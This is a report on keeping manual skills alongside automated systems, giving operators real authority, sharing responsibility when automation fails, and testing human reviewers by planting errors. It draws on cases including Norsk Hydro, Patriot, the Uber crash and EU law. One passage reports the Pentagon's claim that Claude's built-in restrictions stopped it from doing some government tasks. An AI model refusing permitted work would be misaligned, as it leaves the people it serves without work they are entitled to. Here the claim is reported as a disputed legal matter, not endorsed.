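The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, needed its manual fallback for weeks. On 19 March 2019 attackers encrypted files across its network and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay, isolated its plants and rebuilt its systems from backups.

Its smelters and power plants kept running with more manual work than usual, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts worked at only about half its normal capacity in the first days. After a week, that division was at 70 to 80 per cent, except for a unit making building systems, which was still almost at a standstill. Administrative work took longer to recover, and the company postponed its first-quarter results until June. It estimated the cost in the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner (about $65 million to $75 million).

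The BBC reported that employees worked with pen and paper, and that retired workers came back to help run machines the old way. Work still stopped at many production lines. The partial recovery was possible because the company had usable backups, machines with manual settings, and help from retired workers it could not have relied on ten years later.

These cases show that manual work can limit the damage from an attack. They are well known partly because the recovery went well, so they do not show how often manual work succeeds. In both cases, most of the physical equipment still worked. A manual fallback is much less useful if an attack or fault destroys the machines.

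### Choose what to keep

An organisation cannot practise everything, so it should start with the functions on its dependency map that people could take over before serious harm occurs. It should also keep the skills its reviewers need to judge the machine's output, even if nobody would ever do the whole job by hand. An insurance reviewer, for example, needs to understand the rules for a claim but does not need to type up every letter.

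The table shows a possible programme for a ward with 40 nurses. The figures are invented.

| What to keep | Exercise or check | How often | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a dose | Each nurse solves timed cases on paper (15 minutes) | Every three months | 40 hours |
| Noticing a wrong dose | Each nurse reviews past cases, some with errors (15 minutes) | Every three months | 40 hours |
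| Switching the ward to paper | Each nurse takes part in a drill (1 hour) | Twice a year | 80 hours |
| Charts, drug tables and phone numbers | One nurse checks the printed copies (30 minutes) | Every month | 6 hours |

The total is 166 hours a year, which costs about £5,000 at £30 an hour. If the program has an outage long enough to matter once every two years, the exercises have to prevent about £10,000 of harm each time to pay for themselves. A single serious dosing error could cost more than that. But if the program has an independent backup and the two fail together only once in 50 years, the exercises would have to prevent £250,000 of harm each time, and the hospital may have better uses for the nurses' time.

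No single practice interval suits every skill. The ward could test some nurses one month, three months and six months after they last practised. If nearly all are fast and accurate enough after three months, but one in five is not after six, the ward should schedule practice every three months. The results should not count in appraisals, because nurses would have a reason to avoid the test or rehearse only for it.

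### Rotation without the machine

Rotation means people regularly do some of the work without the machine. This keeps them familiar with ordinary cases, which a separate exercise may not do. But when the machine improves results, the work done without it will turn out worse.

Suppose AI helps doctors find adenomas in 35 of every 100 patients instead of 30, and that without practice their unaided rate would drop to 24. If they do 100 of every 1,000 examinations unaided as practice, they will find adenomas in about five fewer patients than they would have with AI. If the AI is unavailable for 20 of the 1,000 examinations, the practice will help them find adenomas in only about one more patient. As a fallback alone, the practice prevents more misses than it causes only if the AI is unavailable for more than about 80 of the 1,000 examinations.

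The balance changes if practice also helps doctors who are using AI find adenomas that it misses. Detecting an adenoma in one more patient per 200 AI-assisted examinations would make up the difference. A hospital should therefore measure performance both with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

Doctors can practise on recorded examinations with known results, which puts no patient at risk. When work allows a second look, such as reading scans, people can judge first and then compare their answer with the machine's. Both methods give people feedback, which unaided work alone may not provide. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

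### Teach novices before they depend on the machine

An organisation can require new staff to do a task unaided to a set standard before they may delegate it to a program. A trainee nurse could work out doses by hand until she gets 50 in a row right, with a colleague checking each one before she gives the drug. After that, she could use a program that shows its answer only after she has entered her own.

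This slows down her first months, and some trainees may learn faster with a good AI tool, as the AI-trained doctors may have. The organisation should therefore test what she can do unaided rather than ban her from using AI to learn. A junior programmer could ask an assistant to explain an error message but write the fix herself. If trainees who learn with AI pass the unaided test as often as the others, the organisation has no reason to make them learn without it.

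Many junior tasks are worth little in themselves, but they train the people who will later review the software's work. That is a reason to keep giving some of them to people, even though managers may object that software is cheaper and faster. If a company automates all of them, it has to pay for that training separately or hire experienced people from companies that still provide it. If its competitors also hire instead of training, eventually few experienced people will be left to hire.

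### Timed drills

An organisation can test whether it can work by hand by running a drill in which staff use only what they would have in a real failure. Exercises for individuals do not test this. On the ward, a manager could choose an ordinary shift, tell the nurses that the program is down, and time how long they take to prepare the first correct dose on paper. A nurse who is not taking part could use the program, still running in another room, to check each dose before anyone gives it.

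During a drill, the manager should block access to everything that would fail along with the program. If the paper charts are in a file on the same server, the drill should stop there until someone finds a printed copy. A drill can also reveal that only one person has the key to a cupboard or that the phone list is three years old. Fixing these problems costs little and may save more time than further training.

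Some drills should last more than an hour. A team may cope well until the shift changes, or until it has to enter a day's paper records into the restored system. The ward could run one drill across a shift change each year. A company like Norsk Hydro could run one plant on paper for a day, then use the result to estimate how many extra people it would need to work that way for a month.

Drills reduce output and can cause mistakes, so an organisation should begin with a simulation and move to real work only when staff can do the task safely. It should also set a target before each drill. For example, if a ward's next urgent dose is due in 30 minutes and the team takes 45, the ward has no working fallback for that dose, even if everyone performed well.

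### Skills worth giving up

Some skills are not worth the effort of maintaining. Most offices rightly don't make their staff practise long division in case the calculators fail. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with calculators and autopilot, and argue that doctors can usefully spend the time a tool saves on other parts of the examination.

But calculators fail one at a time, so a colleague can lend another. If every ward in a hospital uses the same dosing service, one fault can leave them all without it and with nothing to borrow. An organisation can more safely give up a skill if it has an independent replacement for the machine, if the work can wait for a repair, or if people could relearn the skill before the delay did any harm.

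People cannot do some jobs by hand, such as maintaining DynamoDB's DNS records. Having AWS's staff practise that job would give little protection, but they still need to know how to correct a bad record and restart the automation.

Before paying to preserve a skill, an organisation should check that the automated system is worth using. Zhou says her hospital tried a colonoscopy AI for three months and found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with it and 41.8 per cent without. The hospital stopped using it, so its doctors practise the skill in their ordinary work.

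If an organisation gives up a skill, someone responsible for the service should make that decision openly and record on the dependency map what will happen when the machine fails. A bank might decide that if its loan approval program fails, it will stop offering new loans for up to a week because nobody will be able to assess them by hand. That may be cheaper than keeping staff trained to do so. The bank would have to reconsider if it later used the same program to approve emergency payments, because those customers could not wait a week.

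## Give the decision-maker authority, and place responsibility where control lies

A nurse who can calculate a dose by hand still cannot protect a patient if only the ward manager may override the dosing program and he has gone home. An organisation that puts a person in charge of a machine's decisions should be able to show that this person can reject them, and it should hold people responsible only for what they could control.

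### What real authority requires

A decision-maker has real authority only if they can stop the system, have the information to know when to stop it, have enough time to do so, and are not penalised for a reasonable override. If any of these conditions is missing, they have little control, even if they are formally in charge.

The authority to stop an automated system has to exist in practice as well as in a manual. Whoever is on duty, at any hour, needs the switch, the login and permission to use them. The switch should work even when the rest of the system has failed. Knight Capital's staff could see a huge position building up, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router.

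The Boeing 737 Max shows that people need information as well as the power to override an automated system. Boeing had added software called MCAS to prevent conditions that could lead to a stall. Pilots could override it, but Kahn and colleagues write that Boeing did not communicate the change well. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots on both flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the hazard.

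Managers can reduce the time people have to make decisions without changing their formal powers. A bank reviewer may have the authority to refuse any account closure, but if her target gives her half the time she needs for each account, she cannot examine them all properly.

Managers can easily impose penalties by accident. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a one in five chance that a dose is wrong. A wrong dose would cause £10,000 of harm on average, and holding the dose for a check costs £50. She should hold it, because this prevents £2,000 of expected harm. Holding it would be worthwhile even if the chance of an error were one in 100. But four out of five such holds will be unnecessary, so a manager who judges each one by its result will conclude that she is usually wrong. If he reprimands her, she will learn to wait until she is nearly certain.

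The fair way to judge a nurse's override is by whether it was reasonable given what she knew, and the same test should apply when she accepts the program's answer. Otherwise approval becomes the safe choice, because she takes all the blame for a bad override, while some of the blame for an error she approved falls on the program. Managers should still review each nurse's overrides. Over several hundred decisions, they can see whether the overrides catch errors, and offer training if they don't.

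One useful question for an auditor is when somebody last stopped the system and what happened to that person afterwards.

### Who answers for what

Responsibility should follow control, but several people usually control different parts of the same system. An organisation could start from this table and replace each role with the name of the person who holds it.

| | What they control | What they must do | What they should answer for |
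|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The design, the displays, the built-in limits and the updates | State what the system cannot do, provide a stop that works, and warn customers about faults and changes | Defects, and limits that it hid or described wrongly |
| **Deploying organisation** | Where to use the system, how many people to employ, and what targets to set | Test the system in its own conditions, appoint trained people with the power to refuse, and maintain a fallback | Unsuitable uses, and reviews that nobody has time to do |
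| **Supervisor** | Shifts, queues, practice and the response to overrides | Check that people have enough time, pass on their warnings, and support reasonable stops | Overload or warnings that the supervisor knew about and ignored |
| **Operator** | Their own attention and the individual decision | Look at the evidence, refuse or stop when something seems wrong, and report it | Carelessness or rule-breaking when they had real authority |

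When the dosing program reads pounds as kilograms, the developer is responsible if it left the required unit out of the instructions. The hospital is responsible if it connected the program to its records without testing the connection. The ward manager is responsible if he did nothing about nurses' reports of odd doses. A nurse is responsible if she skipped a required weighing that she had time to do. All four may have contributed, and finding fault with one does not clear the others.

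Sharing responsibility this way risks everybody leaving a problem to somebody else. Each duty therefore needs one named person, including duties that fall between two organisations, such as telling the ward that an update has changed how the program rounds a dose.

Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 keeps developers fully accountable for code they write with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code counts as unverified until they review it, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to anything critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, making faults easier to trace. This division of responsibility is reasonable as long as developers have time for the reviews. If a manager doubles the output target without adding reviewers, the manager should share responsibility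 for missed faults.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are very similar systems run under different rules. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Either can be set to leave identification to people, to identify threats automatically but require a person to engage them, or to fire without human input unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services have used these options.

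The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said that the Army's training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust the system.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he had mistaken for an enemy missile system.

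A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew received no friendly identification signal from the jet. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to recognise generic threats, but not the specific threats in Iraq or false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

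The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It said the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. The reason for favouring automatic fire applied to ballistic missiles but much less to aircraft, because Iraq's air force hardly flew and almost any aircraft overhead was friendly.

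In some of these incidents Patriot was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack, so the crews had the power to refuse. But they lacked the training and information to doubt what the screen showed, and in the Tornado's case they also had little time. The people who chose the default mode and designed the training controlled much more of the outcome than a crew could in one minute.

The Navy tended to rely on people. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty and placed heavy responsibility on the sailors on watch.

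People can also misread a machine that is right. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a military jet. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

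This comparison shows that two organisations can buy almost the same machine and give its operators very different amounts of control. It cannot show which approach is safer, because there were only a few accidents, the missions differed, and the Navy's manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may partly reflect lessons from it.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

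The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a marked crossing. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

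The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving.

Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars some months earlier. A camera recorded the remaining driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and the NTSB called its safety culture inadequate.

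Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The NTSB found that her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her. She said she was only listening to the show, and her lawyers argued that she had been checking work messages. She looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

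The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and noted that the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was impaired and had crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

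### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, who had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The Uber case fits this description only partly. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel and probably enough time, so she had more control than the term suggests. Most people would say that a driver who spends a third of a trip looking away bears some responsibility. But Uber had assigned one person to watch for rare failures for a long time, a task that people are known to do badly. It had also removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse and the automatic brake that might have made up for it.

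Blaming Vasquez alone would have left the next test car just as dangerous. Only Uber could change how the cars were set up and staffed, and when it resumed testing it put two people in each car, monitored their attention, removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

US regulators have taken a similar view of Tesla's Autopilot. Kahn and colleagues describe a federal investigation that found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role. It concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A company that can foresee a mistake can design for it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more alerts and checks. Four months later the regulator opened a new investigation, which included the update.

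Operators should sometimes face consequences, because a driver who knows that the company will always take the blame has less reason to watch the road. Before disciplining an operator, an organisation should establish whether she had the power, information and time to act, and whether other people in the same position usually manage to. If most of them would have failed too, the fault lies mainly in how the job was set up.

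### What the law requires

Laws differ in how much they ask of the person and how much of the organisation:

| Rule | The person | The organisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Has no direct duty under these articles, but must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | The developer builds in the means of oversight, and the user organisation appoints competent people with authority |
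| GDPR, Article 22 | Has no direct duty, but must be able to change the result for the review to count | Must not leave significant decisions solely to a machine unless an exception applies |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Must take over when the car requests it | Answers for how the car drives itself |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Must use the weapon with care and within the law | Must design, test and review weapons so that people can exercise judgement |

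Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

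Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

These articles cover the power to stop a system and the information needed to know when to stop it. "Support" could include enough time and protection from penalties, but the Act does not explicitly require either. It also sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company could comply with much of the wording by providing a stop button, a training course and reviewers who approve everything.

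Companies also have longer to prepare than they expected. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

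European data protection authorities have said that a human signature does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score when it decides whom to accept. The bank that closes accounts could therefore face the same question about its risk scores, even if an employee makes the final decision. Britain has since relaxed its own version of Article 22, but its test is still whether human involvement was meaningful.

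The UK's Automated Vehicles Act goes furthest in matching responsibility to control. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. Uber's test car would not have qualified. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be guilty of offences that result from how the car drives, such as speeding. A company registered with the government is responsible for how the car drives instead.

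The person must still take over after a request from the car, and becomes responsible for the driving once the time allowed runs out. The car must give her enough time and deal with the situation safely if she does not respond. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have not yet had to decide how much time is enough.

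### Autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

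This does not mean that a person must approve every attack. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the update, said it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the people involved must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The department must test the weapons realistically and train their operators. Senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, such as Patriot and AEGIS, are generally exempt.

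The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by early September and a review every year after that. No new version seems to have appeared by late November, so the 2023 text probably still applies. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants faster adoption of such weapons, argues that the update should explicitly cover software that directs them. If one program chooses targets for hundreds of drones, a review of the drones alone would miss the most important decision.

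The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people saw the memorandum's provisions on contractors as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The designation keeps Anthropic's models out of defence systems and contract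 work.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", because restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to prevent threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

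The outcome is still open. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation because she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

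The dispute is partly about who controls a weapon. A commander cannot properly answer for a system that may refuse an order because of a limit he does not know about. But he also has little control over an unreliable weapon if he cannot tell when it is about to choose the wrong target. The appeals court did not decide whether current AI is reliable enough. If the government takes away a developer's power to restrict how its model is used, it should take on more responsibility for that use. The developer would still be responsible for disclosing faults it knows about.

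### Do oversight rules make flawed systems look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, while others protect human discretion or demand "meaningful" human input. He found that the policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's output reliably and correct its mistakes, which research suggests people mostly cannot do.

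Green's second objection is that the policies legitimise flawed systems without correcting them. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a fraud-detection program, and 300 of every 1,000 people the program flags are innocent. That error rate might stop the purchase. If the agency promises that a caseworker will check every case, the program may seem acceptable. But if caseworkers catch only a fifth of the errors, 240 of those 300 innocent people will still lose their benefits. The agency can then blame the caseworkers, and the supplier can say that its program only made recommendations.

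Recent American policies leave room for this problem. The Department of Homeland Security bars officials from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits, but an official who approves the output after a glance might satisfy that wording. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

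Organisations may also lack the staff to carry out the oversight their rules call for. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, although Pentagon guidelines encourage this. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

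Supporters of oversight can reply that organisations should have to prove that it works. Green proposes something similar. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, which controls the design and staffing, before any caseworker could be blamed.

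A small town council cannot run a large trial to meet such a requirement, and a long approval process can delay a program that would have reduced errors. Reviewers who do well in a test may also become less careful after a year. It therefore makes sense to demand the strongest proof for key decisions, let small organisations use evidence from similar ones, and repeat the tests.

Proof that reviewers catch errors also doesn't fully answer Green's objection. Even if caseworkers corrected nearly every mistaken fraud score, citizens could still reasonably object to the government scoring them at all. The people who decide whether to adopt the system are responsible for addressing that objection.

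If the evidence shows that caseworkers catch few errors, the agency should improve the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard. It should then judge the program as if no caseworker were there. With 300 innocent people in every 1,000 cases, the agency would probably not buy the program.

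## Test the people and the machine together

A welfare agency that relies on caseworkers to catch a program's errors has to find out how many they catch. The supplier's accuracy figures do not show this, because they cover only the program. A log of signatures does not show it either, because caseworkers can sign files without reading them.

Testing the people and the program separately doesn't show how accurate they will be together. Suppose the program is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases, caseworkers alone are right about 85 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 22 cases in every 100. The final decisions would be right 98.5 per cent of the time if the caseworkers always settled those disagreements correctly, but only 76.5 per cent of the time if they always settled them wrongly, which is worse than either the program or the caseworkers alone.

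### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment, suggest that oversight may count as successful if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

A system can meet one standard and fail the other. People who used AI to look for fake hotel reviews did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. By the end of the heart-sound experiment, the physicians easily beat a program that was always wrong, but they did worse than physicians judging without it.

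Each standard is easy to meet when the comparison is weak, so an organisation should choose the one that matches what it would otherwise do. If a bank would otherwise let its program close accounts on its own, its reviewers must improve on the program's decisions. If staff would otherwise decide without the program, the program must not make their decisions worse. When both alternatives are realistic, the combination should do at least as well as the better of the two. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the term "synergy" in *Keeping an Eye on AI* for cases where people and AI together outperform either alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Most combinations in the pooled experiments described earlier did not achieve it.

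The bank could compare all three arrangements on past cases with known answers. But reviewers who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual, so the bank also needs to test them during ordinary work.

### Plant errors in ordinary work

Airports already do this with threat image projection, which adds false threats to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The method works as follows:

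1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. This airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each.
2. Software adds one of these items, at a random position, to the image of a real bag. At this airport it did so for 2.9 per cent of bags.
3. The screener knows that such tests happen but not when. On suspecting a prohibited item, the screener presses a button.
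4. A message immediately shows whether the item was false. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the real bag.
5. If the screener does not respond in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.
6. The software records each hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

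Some planted images look artificial, so Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the planted images, 79 per cent on average, so a screener who scores 90 per cent on planted images will probably miss more than one real threat in ten. The data did not show how often screeners raised false alarms.

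A bank could plant errors in a similar way, by taking past cases where the program was wrong, changing the identifying details and putting them in the reviewers' normal queue. It should also plant cases where the program was right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The software must keep decisions on planted cases from affecting real customers. The planted cases should include every serious kind of error the bank knows about, though the bank cannot plant kinds that nobody has thought of.

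### Why people miss rare errors

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is now called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

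Professional training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it among airport staff. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers than six of them did when they later read all 100 cases as one set.

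Detection can be worse still for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a very large number of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

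These results come from searching images, which is a different task from reading a customer's file. But a bank that tests its reviewers on a training day, with errors in half the cases, should still expect them to catch a smaller share of errors at work, where errors are rarer.

Planting errors makes them less rare, so it can improve the performance it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 planted ones, with feedback, among 250 ordinary trials. When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting one kind of error may therefore do little to help reviewers find another. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*,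 a 2016 study, planting test cases was no better at improving detection than having two people screen each image.

### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good outputs from bad (sensitivity, *d′*) from the amount of evidence a person needs before objecting (the criterion, *c*). If *H* is the share of errors that a reviewer rejects and *F* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject, then:

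*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means less readiness to object.

Suppose Ann rejects 80 per cent of errors and 20 per cent of correct outputs, while Ben rejects 50 per cent and 4.6 per cent. Both have a *d′* of about 1.68, so they are equally good at telling errors from correct outputs. Ann's *c* is 0 and Ben's is 0.84. A manager who looked only at detection rates might send Ben for training when he just needs to know how cautious the bank wants him to be.

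The right level of caution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, Ann catches six more errors than Ben in every 1,000 cases, but rejects about 151 more correct outputs. Her approach is better only if missing an error does more than about 25 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

Rarity seems mainly to affect people's readiness to object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one (Hedges' *g* of 1.80), but their ability to recognise one did not change reliably. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

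The shift was also larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because people were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. So telling reviewers the result of every case could make them less ready to object when errors are rare. Feedback on planted errors instead reminds them that errors occur. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase. An organisation that plants errors should therefore track wrongful overrides as well as detection.

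### How many planted errors are enough?

The number of planted errors needed to estimate a detection rate is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the expected detection rate, *m* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. For a detection rate near 50 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples *n* to about 384. In a small test, a reviewer who catches all ten planted errors could still have a true detection rate as low as about 74 per cent.

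Suppose a reviewer at a bank handles 60 cases a day and the program makes one error in 200. She would have to review 19,200 cases, over 320 working days, to encounter 96 real errors, and somebody else would have to find the ones she missed. If the bank plants errors in 2 per cent of her cases, she will encounter 96 planted errors in 80 working days. But she will see errors about five times as often as usual, so the test will probably overstate how well she normally catches them. Planting errors in only 0.5 per cent of cases changes her work less, but reaching 96 planted errors again takes 320 working days.

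Even at the lower rate, ten reviewers would together see 96 planted errors in 32 working days. Their pooled results would be enough to judge whether the review process works, but not whether any one reviewer is doing well.

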